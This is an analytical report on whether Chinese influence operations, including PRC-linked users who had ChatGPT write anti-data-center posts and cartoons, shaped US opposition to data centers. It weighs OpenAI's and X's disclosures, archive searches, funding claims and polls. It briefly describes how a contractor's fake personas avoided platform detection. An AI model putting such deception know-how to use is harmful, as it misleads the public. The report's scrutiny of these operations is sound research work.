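China has a large industry that could employ such people. Companies in it monitor public opinion online and supply tools and staff to influence it. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, puts the industry's value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

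Most of the demand comes from officials who worry about complaints at home. Public anger can end a local official's career, and in 2016 the central government told offices at every level to monitor public opinion and respond to it. Many of these offices lacked the staff and technology to do this. Ong, Nie and Lee (2026) studied more than 3,000 procurement documents and conducted a dozen interviews. They found that the state used private companies and the commercial arms of state-owned ones to make up for its technical limits.

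ChinaFile's *Message Control*, a study of some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020, gives the most detailed picture of who bought monitoring services. Propaganda departments appeared most often, followed by the police, but courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices also bought them. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and government offices each sought their own system.

Some government bodies wanted to post as well as monitor. In 2017 the traffic police in Lanzhou, a city in north-western China, planned to use software from a company called Eefung that would reply automatically and upvote other comments to bury criticism. Beijing's high court asked for 10,000 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that would appear to belong to people in many cities.

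Local offices were also interested in foreign platforms. The police in Tieling, a small city in the north-east, wanted thousands of accounts that could comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from millions of internet addresses. OpenAI believes a contractor for Chinese provinces ran "Data Center Bandwagon", and Tieling's request makes it less surprising that such a contractor would use American platforms. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, explains that officials want to include Western sites in their work because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them, and a scandal that starts there can spread back to China.

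A procurement notice shows what an office wanted to buy, but not what it received or how it used the product. ChinaFile's *Methodology* also notes that its researchers could not report first-hand in China. Contracts for overseas social media work are common and need not involve deception. ChinaTalk's *Selling China's Story* found hundreds of notices for such work between 2013 and 2020, from every province. In many of these arrangements, a company took over an agency's social media operations for a set period.

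The notices may help explain why operators keep producing posts that nobody reads. Beijing's high court wanted software that would give its commenters points for original comments, with more for posting quickly and none for comments of three characters or fewer. None of the features ChinaFile describes checked whether a comment had changed anyone's mind. If a contractor's clients use similar measures, it can meet its targets with a large batch of short, varied comments, which is what the "Tech and Tariffs" users asked ChatGPT to write.

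GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the best-documented contractors because its internal documents leaked and Vanderbilt University archived them. By 2009, it was selling a system for monitoring public opinion. The leaked documents show it was experimenting with AI that could write and spread comments by itself. To avoid detection, GoLaxy had each fake persona post from a single device with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone.

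Ohlberg warns against exaggerating what GoLaxy could do. The documents suggest it struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. Researchers found its accounts were at an early stage. OpenAI has not said that GoLaxy was the company behind "Data Center Bandwagon", and many other companies sell similar services. In November 2024 Google named four Chinese public relations companies that ran fake news sites, including Shanghai Haixun Technology, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*.

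Contractors seeking business could also have produced posts that match a five-year plan without any official ordering them. Ohlberg writes that companies in this business adopt the party's language to show that they share its priorities. A contractor that read about the AI plan in October 2025 could have added American AI to its campaigns to impress existing clients or attract new ones.

### Why use an American model?

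OpenAI found it "ironic" that the operators in its June report had used an American model to write about American AI, since in February it had reported a preference for Chinese models.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the February report describes police teams, whereas the "Data Center Bandwagon" users probably worked for a private company, which had no obvious reason to follow the same strategy. The police teams did not use only Chinese models either. One monthly report mentioned YOLOv8, a non-Chinese program that recognises objects in images, alongside the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The person who described the strategy was also using ChatGPT to edit the reports.

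That person may have preferred ChatGPT for office work. In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that people linked to Chinese government bodies seemed to be using its models as individuals, not because their institutions had adopted them on a large scale. It also found Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT to write phishing emails while looking into what they could automate with DeepSeek. People who use several models can choose the most convenient one for each task.

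Language may be another reason the operators used ChatGPT, though it would not alone require an American model, since DeepSeek also writes fluent English. Ohlberg notes that Chinese companies are short of staff with good foreign language skills, and that generative AI can make up for this. Images may have mattered more, because ChatGPT could write a comment, draw the cartoon and add a caption in one place, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 produce text. But other Chinese models can make images, and neither cluster needed an American model to format a list of links.

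The simplest explanation for the apparent irony is that OpenAI mainly finds operations that use its own models. The memes about Takaichi are an example of what operations that don't use OpenAI's models might look like. OpenAI found the memes on several websites, but only because one user had mentioned their hashtag to ChatGPT.

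## How far did the posts spread, and what did X's disclosure of August 2026 add?

The posts hardly spread, as far as anyone outside X can tell. OpenAI reported little or no reaction to most of the posts it found, and in late August an outside researcher found no reaction to dozens of the accounts. On 27 August, X disclosed roughly how many accounts there were and said they were part of a much larger bot farm, but it did not publish figures on how many people saw the posts.

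### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI judged the spread with the Breakout Scale. Nimmo, one of the leaders of the investigation, had devised it in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. *The Breakout Scale* ranks operations by where their material travelled, which outside investigators can observe. They rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can't easily say whether it succeeded.

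| Category | Definition | Hypothetical example for the data center posts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Spreads in one community on one platform | Only other fake accounts on X share the cartoons |
| Two | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | The team also posts the cartoons on Facebook, where nobody else shares them |
| Three | Spreads in several communities on several platforms | Residents' groups on X and Facebook share the cartoons |
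| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A newspaper quotes a fake account as a real electricity customer |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor reposts a cartoon |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | A state regulator opens an inquiry because of the posts |

The scale does not measure readership, so a rating needs engagement figures beside it. An operation with no readers and one with 10,000 readers in a single community on X both belong in Category One. A team can move up to Category Two just by opening accounts on a second platform, even if nobody looks at them.

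### What rating do the two clusters deserve?

OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, with activity on one platform and no evidence of breakout. OpenAI wrote that most of the posts it identified had "little or no observable engagement". It found no sign that real accounts with large followings had amplified the stories about leaked ChatGPT data, or that those stories had spread beyond X.

OpenAI gave no totals for posts, likes or views, and its word "most" means a few posts may have done better. The rating also covers only what OpenAI found. The users had also asked for material in Chinese, Italian and Japanese, and OpenAI does not say where all of it appeared. If the users posted any of it outside X, the operation was on more than one platform and belongs in Category Two.

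OpenAI gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no rating of its own, and its case study of the campaign has no section on impact. It discusses reach only in the report's introduction and conclusion, where it says that it found no meaningful breakout and that neither campaign seemed to gain much authentic engagement. According to the case study, the users' English and Chinese output appeared "across multiple social media platforms", but OpenAI names only X for the data center posts. The other platforms may have carried only the material for Chinese people overseas.

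On this evidence, the data center posts belong in Category One, and the cluster as a whole probably belongs in Category Two. The higher rating would reflect the number of sites the users posted on and wouldn't mean that more people read the posts.

It makes more sense to rate an operation on the attention it won before anyone exposed it than to count later news coverage. Newspapers and websites described the cartoons in June, July and August, and politicians commented on them, which could literally meet the definitions of Categories Four and Five. But journalists presented the cartoons as foreign propaganda and knew about them only because OpenAI and X had exposed them.

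OpenAI used a scale that its own investigator had designed. That would be more worrying if the rating had been high, because a foreign campaign that had reached millions of Americans would have been a bigger story and a better argument for OpenAI's policy views. Nimmo instead told reporters in June that "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The larger problem is that Brookings meant the scale to rest on evidence that others can verify, and OpenAI did not publish a list of the X accounts it had rated.

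### Work that needs only a few readers

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale, which suits operations that try to go viral, works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. Its example is a commercial service, exposed by the AI company Anthropic in April 2025, that used fake personas to promote political messages for its clients. Anthropic said at the time that investigators needed new ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of communities.

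This criticism applies to only part of what the "Data Center Bandwagon" users did. A cartoon about electricity bills has to reach many people to have any effect, so a Category One rating means the data center posts failed. But the messages to a YouTuber needed only one reader, and the users' plan for Facebook, which called for believable characters who first post about daily life, could have gone as intended for months with very little engagement. The low rating for the posts on X doesn't measure whether either of these efforts succeeded.

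### X's announcement

On 27 August, X's Global Government Affairs account announced that the company's safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 (0.1%) had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reproduces the announcement.

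X attached several screenshots. One showed a comic strip with the complaint "Electricity ratepayers get stuck with the cost!" at the bottom.

Some people soon cited the larger number instead of the smaller one. Chris Stewart, a former congressman, told Deseret News (2026) that "it's not just 200; it's probably 200,000", although X had attributed posts about data centers to only 200 accounts.

Even a bot farm of 200,000 accounts is small by X's standards. In evidence to the UK Parliament, X reported suspending 282.6 million accounts for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" in the year to September 2025. That is about 774,000 a day, or 200,000 roughly every six hours. Many of the suspended accounts were presumably ordinary spam, and a small network can still matter if people read it, but the size of the farm alone is no reason for alarm.

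X left out most of what a reader would need to judge the case. It did not list the accounts, name an operator, explain why it suspected China or say when the posts appeared. It also gave no figures for followers, engagement or views.

Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* pointed out that X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were posting. This is the biggest gap in the disclosure, because those posts would help show whether the farm was a commercial service or worked mainly for a political client.

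X also has an interest in the subject. Its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers, as Axios noted. X did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

### Did X remove the accounts?

News outlets disagreed about whether X had suspended the accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended the offending accounts, and SC Media wrote that X had suspended the whole network of roughly 200,000 accounts. Axios wrote that it was unclear what action X would take, if any.

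Axios was right about the wording. X said that it takes manipulation seriously and "suspend[s] accounts that violate our Authenticity policy". This describes X's general practice and implies, without stating, that X had suspended these accounts or would do so. DiResta likewise wrote that X had only "implied" a takedown.

X had probably suspended many of the 200 accounts months earlier. Linvill later found some of them in an archive of suspended accounts, and all the posts he found there dated from January. Nobody outside X knows the status of the rest of the farm. X may not have removed them all. According to DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory once found 81 accounts still active on X after Meta had linked them to China.

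TechRadar's headline also said the bot farm had posted "to thousands of followers". X's statement contains no follower counts, and the article itself says X shared no figures for reach.

### Largely the June operation again

Much of what X showed in August was already public. Engadget noticed that at least two of the images in X's screenshots had appeared in OpenAI's June report. Both disclosures also included the hashtag #capacityauction and the picture of rich data center owners profiting while households pay.

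Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers* quotes a July *New York Times* article that described one of these cartoons, a comic strip showing a tycoon smoking a cigar and clutching bags of cash. Its makers had designed it to look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. OpenAI told the *Times* that people in China had made it with ChatGPT. One of the posts that X published in August promoted an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, which is consistent with an attempt to pass as a Maryland outlet.

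The wording of X's announcement was also similar to OpenAI's. In June, OpenAI had described an attempt to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and wider tech policies". X used the same eight words in a row, from "manipulate" to "and", before turning to energy policy. Whoever drafted the announcement had very likely read OpenAI's report.

The findings from OpenAI and X describe largely the same posts, so X's disclosure added less than it first appeared to. TechRadar presented them as two cases that together implied a deliberate Chinese effort, which exaggerates the evidence for a wider campaign. X may even have started from the posts in OpenAI's report and looked for related accounts.

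X holds the accounts' login records, so it could still have supplied independent evidence about who ran them. But it did not say whether it had used those records, and it called the accounts only "suspected" Chinese ones. Its disclosure somewhat supports OpenAI's attribution, but less than it would have if X had explained its method.

X's disclosure added two useful numbers. X counted 200 accounts that posted about data centers, a figure OpenAI had never given, and reported a farm of 200,000 accounts, which OpenAI's report does not mention. The 200 accounts may not match OpenAI's cluster exactly, because X showed only a few posts and some of the accounts could have belonged to a different team.

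DiResta found it remarkable that almost three months had passed between the two announcements, because platforms used to talk to one another about such networks. Neither OpenAI's report nor X's statement mentions any exchange of information between the companies.

### Linvill's search

The day after X's announcement, Business Insider published the results of a check by Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how the check worked.

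X had not named any accounts, so Linvill looked for them on a Clemson platform that keeps data from accounts X has suspended. Linvill searched it for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots.

The search returned 90 posts, all from January and part of a campaign that lasted only a few days. Most were little more than links. Linvill found at least 59 accounts with no engagement and concluded that X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. He called the episode a "non-story" and told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers".

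Linvill gave Business Insider a spreadsheet of the results, which Stan's outlet had not reviewed. This is still the best public evidence on reach, because Linvill does not work for OpenAI or X and he examined the posts directly instead of relying on either company's summary.

The phrase "no real humans" slightly overstates the data. Zero engagement means that nobody liked, shared or answered a post, but people may still have seen it, since most people who see a post do none of these things.

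A rough calculation shows how many readers the accounts could have had. If one real reader in 100 reacts to a post, the chance of getting no reactions from 300 views is 0.99^300, or about 5%. More than 300 views from real people across all 59 accounts would therefore very likely have produced at least one reaction. If only one reader in 1,000 reacts, the limit rises to about 3,000 views. Both rates are invented, but either one implies a tiny audience for a country of more than 300 million people.

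X's announcement of the bot farm had 3.2 million views by 1 September, more than 1,000 times the higher of these limits. Views overstate the number of readers, since one user can see a post several times and many scroll past without reading. Even so, far more people probably saw the cartoons in X's screenshots than on the fake accounts. They saw them labelled as the work of suspected Chinese accounts, which makes the cartoons less likely to persuade anyone.

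### What one hashtag can miss

The 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200 that X counted. A summary attached to Stan's article says that "most" of the bots X blamed had zero engagement, but the published numbers support that claim only for the accounts Linvill found, and nobody outside X has examined the others.

The search probably missed some posts even from those 59 accounts. Linvill counted two or three posts per account, which would make 118 to 177 in total, but only 90 posts in the archive carried the hashtag. The missing ones may have used #datacenters, #datacentersuccess or no hashtag.

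Searching for the hashtag also limits the results to posts about one event. PJM held its auction in December, and people had little reason to write #capacityauction a few months later. The January dates of all 90 posts therefore show only when the operators wrote about that auction. They could have posted in the spring about water use or a proposed data center without those posts appearing in the results.

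A more serious limitation is that the archive covers only suspended accounts. The accounts most likely to have influenced anyone, those that escaped detection and built a following, would be missing, so a search of the archive will tend to find accounts that had little influence. Posts on Facebook and other platforms would be missing too.

The missing posts could matter because a network whose posts mostly get little attention can still have one that many people see, and a search that finds only some of the posts might miss it. In October 2022, for example, Twitter (now X) gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which it connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes. But the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

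There is no sign that this happened with the data center posts. OpenAI could match ChatGPT's output to posts on X regardless of their hashtags, and it found no meaningful breakout. A cartoon with tens of thousands of reactions would also have been easy for journalists to find once OpenAI published examples in June. Linvill's search had gaps, so the operation may have included more than 90 posts, but those gaps aren't evidence of a larger audience.

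Linvill's experience shows how hard such small operations are to spot without a lead. When OpenAI published its report in June, he told NPR that "we haven't found much" in the search for a coordinated Chinese effort against data centers, according to WNYC. The posts dated from five months earlier, but he found them only in August, after X's screenshots gave him a hashtag to look for.

### Has anyone published more since?

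Searches up to early December 2026 found no further data on these accounts from X, OpenAI or independent researchers. The most recent analysis found was DiResta's article of 2 September. X has not released the posts or said what the rest of the bot farm was doing.

Releasing them would revive a practice from before Musk bought Twitter in 2022, when the company often gave researchers the data from networks it had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such networks and other influence operations between 2019 and 2024, using data from several platforms. If X released similar data for the 200 accounts, researchers could count every post and look for the rare one that succeeded.

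Other Chinese operators remained active on X in the meantime. In June and July 2026, fake accounts from the Spamouflage network tried to disrupt events in the United States and Europe that were critical of the Chinese Communist Party by spreading altered flyers on X and Facebook. *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, Fulde-Hardy's report for the research company Graphika, describes this activity, and its published summary does not mention data centers.

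## Did China cause the American opposition to data centers?

China probably didn't cause the opposition, or caused at most a small part of it. Chinese operators posted about data centers, and a socialist party linked to a pro-Beijing donor's network has campaigned against them, successfully in one county. But Americans were fighting data centers before the January posts, and opposition kept growing after the last known posts.

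People in this argument often treat three separate claims as one:

- Chinese operators posted about data centers.
- Chinese money or state media supports the American opponents.
- China caused a significant part of the opposition.

OpenAI's report is good evidence that PRC-linked operations posted about American data centers. It describes no payments to American campaign groups, and its finding that hardly anyone reacted to the posts counts against the idea that China caused the opposition.

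### The accusation in Congress

The theory that China caused the opposition was popular before OpenAI published its report. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described it as "emerging" and far-fetched. Later that month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said any place trying to build data centers was "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". Fortune (2026) noted that he offered no concrete evidence.

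On 4 June Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote with two subcommittee chairs to FBI director Kash Patel and two White House technology advisers. According to Gizmodo, they cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June.

The Republicans who called on the FBI to investigate could not have relied on OpenAI's report, which came out six days after their letter. Their main sources were the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) and a report by Power The Future. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) describes Power The Future as an advocacy group that supports fossil fuels. Power The Future says its report is about environmental organisations and "billionaire-backed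 donor networks". According to Axios, the letter also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That estimate measures how successful the opponents were, but it is not evidence of who was behind them.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the request. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported the next day that pro-AI groups were tracking a barrage of messages that they believed came from bots and blamed largely on China.

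John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded more carefully to OpenAI's report. He said there were "legitimate questions about data centres", according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*. He distinguished the articles that Chinese state media publish openly from the "more disguised methods" of "some elements in China", which fairly describes what OpenAI found. He also accused the party of dividing Americans through its United Front organisations, which build its influence among people outside the party, but gave no example.

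News searches found no public answer from the FBI or the White House to the House committee. They may have briefed its members privately.

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department on 10 June asking for an investigation. The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that Cotton has access to the most sensitive American intelligence but cited published reports. Secret evidence may still exist, since Cotton could hardly have put it in a public letter. But the public case has to rest on the published reports, which are weaker than his letter suggests.

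### Money from Europe

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which says that foreign-tied charities have moved more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now goes to organisations leading the campaign against data centers. Its main examples are the charities of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Geneva-based Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker.

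In April the American Energy Institute, which criticises environmental campaigns against energy projects, had published a smaller figure. It found that donors in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark had given over $39 million to 12 organisations opposing data centers.

The most detailed criticism of both reports comes from a blogger, Andy Masley. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley's August 2026 review, goes through the main reports one at a time. Masley does not side with the opponents of data centers and thinks many of their fears come from confused reporting. This makes the review more persuasive, because Masley would have had an easier argument if China had been behind those fears.

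Masley found that the donors had given most of this money to climate and progressive groups in general over ten years or more, much of it before the data center boom. Some of those groups later publicly opposed data centers. Neither figure measures how much money funded that opposition, and none of the money came from China.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute tries to connect the Oak Foundation to Beijing by pointing to grants for "greening" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad. Masley traced one of these, a $1 million grant in 2018 to ClimateWorks, a climate charity. Oak gave more than $750 million to American groups over a decade. A climate charity has an obvious reason to want fewer Chinese coal plants, so these grants are poor evidence that China influenced what Oak did in the United States.

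The institute's most specific example is a $1,255,000 grant from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform in 2024. In December 2025 that group was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centers. The institute does not show that the grant had anything to do with data centers. Masley checked the 231 signatories and found that two had loose ties to a donor network aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

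The institute also finds it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after the letter. It says such efficiency "typically distinguishes coordinated advocacy infrastructure from spontaneous grassroots opposition". But one would expect coordinated advocacy when 230 groups sign the same letter. Such advocacy is legal and common, and the speed of the bill doesn't suggest a foreign sponsor.

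It is also unclear who pays for the research. The Bitcoin Policy Institute writes that local debate works "only when the public can see who is bankrolling" the campaigns, but its report does not name the institute's own donors. WNYC describes it as a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the crypto industry. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to advise Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and write his speeches, according to Domino Theory. American nonprofits generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so the American Energy Institute's funding is hard to check too. An undisclosed donor would not make either report wrong, just as a climate group can be right about electricity while taking foreign money.

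### What Chinese state media published

China's state media have criticised American data centers. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in American energy prices, and in March 2026 the newspaper China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". The Bitcoin Policy Institute sees a double standard, because the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.

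The institute is right that China would gain if America built fewer data centers. But CGTN and China Daily published these items under their own names, so readers could take the source into account. The items also followed countless stories on the same subjects in American and other international outlets, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*.

Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring, found about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, according to Masley's summary. That is about four a day across the three countries, and a small fraction of what those outlets published about AI. Much of the Chinese material consisted of boasts about China's own progress and seemed meant for readers in China.

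Masley considers Alethea's report the most serious evidence of foreign interference, but the report's covert examples are mostly Russian. Storm-1516, an operation that researchers link to Russia, published two fake stories about an American company's data centers in Armenia. Alethea also found Facebook pages, run anonymously from Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated material against data centers, apparently to earn money from the attention. Alethea sells protection against such activity, which gives it a reason to find threats, yet its report did not show that any of the activity had changed American opinion.

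### The Singham network

The best evidence of support from people close to the Chinese Communist Party concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. He gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation found that the groups in his network closely followed Chinese government positions and shared staff and office space. Singham worked from an office shared with a Chinese media company. Organisations in the network have supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war group that campaigns against data centers. Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded CodePink.

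This shows that a wealthy supporter of Beijing has funded some of the opponents, but not that Beijing supplied the money. Cotton told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, which Cotton used, "ultimate paymaster" comes from a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news site, so Cotton presented an accusation as a finding.

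On 29 June the institute published a second report, on the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American party that shares leaders with Singham's nonprofits. It listed 21 local campaigns in 14 states in which PSL members had knocked on doors, collected signatures or spoken at council meetings. The institute's companion website, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, counts ten moratoriums, one ban and four scrapped projects among the results, and puts the stalled investment at about $23.6 billion.

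In Prince George's County, Maryland, PSL does seem to have made a difference. The local public radio station described it as leading the fight. PSL trained residents to canvass, collected 20,000 signatures on a petition and brought out large crowds, and the county executive paused permits for data centers.

Most of the other examples are weaker. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and PSL "provided support". The institute counts a $3.6 billion project in Tucson as delayed. The city rejected it, but the developer moved it to land outside the city, where it is going ahead.

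In its May report, the institute counted at least 54 moratoriums that American towns and counties had already passed. Even if PSL had been decisive in all ten moratoriums linked to it, local governments would have passed more than four fifths of the total without it.

The institute does not show that Singham funds PSL. Masley notes that the party dates from 2004, long before Singham built the network, and that it attends almost any large protest to recruit members. It might have joined these campaigns anyway. The second report calls American opposition "real and mostly homegrown", but many people who cite the report leave that phrase out.

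### Kevin O'Leary's accusations

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, made the most specific accusations. He is backing Stratos, a data center in Utah that could use up to 9 gigawatts of power. After residents objected, he said on Fox News that his team had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named the progressive nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, and several people who worked or had worked for them.

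NPR checked the claims in a story that WNYC carried. Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was sending it millions of dollars. The group's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies said that nobody paid the firm for its posts about the project, "let alone any foreign government". O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

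On 25 June O'Leary withdrew the accusation, saying there was "no evidence" that the two organisations or the three people named in the statement had Chinese funding. Fox News later broadcast a correction. Both organisations and two of the three people sued O'Leary for defamation.

The evidence about Singham comes from tax filings and years of reporting, so it is not refuted by O'Leary withdrawing his claim. But the episode shows how the accusation can spread unverified. O'Leary had a project to defend and described technical evidence that nobody else could examine, and the claim aired on national television weeks before he withdrew it.

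### What the polls can and cannot date

Several polls show strong opposition to data centers. Masley cites those by Gallup and Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate. Axios cites those by the University of Pennsylvania and YouGov.

| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | A data center near the respondent (registered voters) | Evenly split |
| University of Pennsylvania | February–March 2026 | New data centers in the respondent's area | 49% opposed |
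| Gallup | March 2026 | A data center in the respondent's area | 71% opposed, 48% strongly |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | A data center near the respondent | 71% opposed, 21% in favour |
| University of Pennsylvania | Early August 2026 | New data centers in the respondent's area | 61% opposed |
| YouGov | Late August 2026 | New data centers' effect on the country | 47% bad, 24% good |

Comparing results from different pollsters is risky. Gallup and the University of Pennsylvania asked about local data centers at nearly the same time, but their results differ by 22 points, which the wording or the answer choices may explain. YouGov asked about the country as a whole, and people can think data centers are good for America but not want one nearby.

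Repeated polls by the same organisation are more useful. Heatmap recorded a large shift in opinion between August 2025 and May 2026. The posts Linvill found, from a few days in January, fall inside that period, but so do higher electricity bills, many new building proposals and months of American news coverage. Two polls nine months apart can't show which of these moved opinion.

The January posts don't explain the University of Pennsylvania's results well. Opposition rose 12 points between its two polls, both of which came after the posts. People could in theory have spread the message for months, but only if some had seen the posts in the first place.

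By the more generous of the earlier estimates, the 59 accounts that Linvill found drew at most about 3,000 views from real people. If all 200 accounts drew views at the same rate, the total would be around 10,000. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.7 million people, so even if every view had won over a different adult, national opinion would have moved by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

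Opposition was also effective before any of the known posts. According to Masley, local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by mid-2025. Google searches for "AI water" first spiked in May 2025, when Bloomberg and the *New York Times* published widely shared articles on the subject. The letter from more than 230 groups came in early December 2025, before the auction that the January posts complained about.

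None of this rules out a longer campaign that nobody has found. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it because the people talking about data centers were "real people with real passions". Nimmo told reporters that the operation he had investigated was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate" and that the debate "existed already".

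### Do people change their minds after seeing foreign posts?

A study of a much larger operation suggests that they seldom do. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined the Russian troll farm's activity during the 2016 presidential election. They surveyed the same Americans more than once during the campaign and matched each person's answers to the posts that could have appeared in that person's Twitter feed.

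Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts' posts. Strong Republicans, who already tended to agree with the posts, saw most of them. Users also saw far more from American news outlets and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study covered only one platform and one election, and the researchers did not choose at random who saw the posts, so they could have missed a small effect. People might also be easier to persuade about data centers than about presidential candidates, because they tend to have firmer views about candidates. But the Russian operation reached a far larger audience than the January posts, and the surveys still showed no clear effect.

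### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI has good reason to want Americans to accept data centers. ChatGPT runs on them, and in January 2025 the company announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. A local moratorium can delay a data center or force its developer to find another site. Axios reported that by August, several Wall Street banks were describing political opposition as a risk to the whole AI sector.

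The report's timing also helped the industry. OpenAI published it six days after the House letter, when advocates of the China theory had little evidence of covert activity on social media, and it gave them a confirmed example. The posts dated from the previous winter, so OpenAI could presumably have published earlier or later, but there is no evidence that it timed the report to support the letter.

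The best argument against suspicion of the report is OpenAI's own finding that the posts hardly spread. Nimmo also contradicted the industry's preferred story to reporters on the day of publication, when that story would have received the most attention.

Linvill, who works for neither OpenAI nor X, later confirmed part of the account. Masley also reports Linvill's argument that a Chinese government serious about influencing this debate would probably not have used OpenAI's own product. This argument is less convincing, because official operators can be careless too. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement in OpenAI's February report used ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns.

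OpenAI's interest probably affected its choice of emphasis more than the accuracy of its findings. The report's title mentions only AI debates, although the same users also harassed dissidents. Many readers see only a title or headline, and they could easily have concluded that China was a major force in the data center debate, which OpenAI's own findings contradict.

### How politicians used the disclosures

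Two days after OpenAI's report came out, E&E News predicted that it would fuel Republican claims of foreign meddling. On 21 July, six House Republicans led by Lance Gooden of Texas wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited OpenAI's report in their first footnote to support concerns that "foreign-linked entities" might be shaping the debate.

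The six members then asked the department to investigate "foreign-linked organizations, advocacy groups, or nonprofit entities" that might be breaking disclosure laws. OpenAI had written about fake accounts, not American advocacy groups. The members did not mention OpenAI's finding that the posts had failed to spread.

The reports also reached local politics. In Prichard, Alabama, residents had collected more than 3,000 signatures against a $93 million data center, and the city council was considering a 480-day moratorium. Yellowhammer News' *Alabamians target of foreign influence campaign stoking opposition to data centers* (2026) said that, according to "congressional investigators", the campaign "wasn't homegrown".

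The article's evidence was the Bitcoin Policy Institute's second report, which says PSL's branch in Mobile organised the opposition. This is relevant to who ran the petition, but it came from an advocacy group, not from congressional investigators. The article also says the House chairmen had cited this report in their request to the FBI, but they wrote that request on 4 June, more than three weeks before the institute published the report.

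Yellowhammer News then cited OpenAI's findings, writing that the operation's message about electricity prices was "nearly word-for-word" the one that had filled Alabama lawmakers' inboxes. State senator Sam Givhan had complained that the emails "were generated by some third party". But American campaign groups routinely give supporters a ready-made email to send, and nothing in OpenAI's findings connects the Chinese operators to emails in Alabama, which is outside the territory of the grid operator PJM. Rising electricity prices could also lead two unconnected groups to complain in similar words.

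Tommy Tuberville, a US senator and the Republican candidate for governor, told Alabama's sheriffs that opponents of data centers were listening to "nonsense they see on social media that's coming from China".

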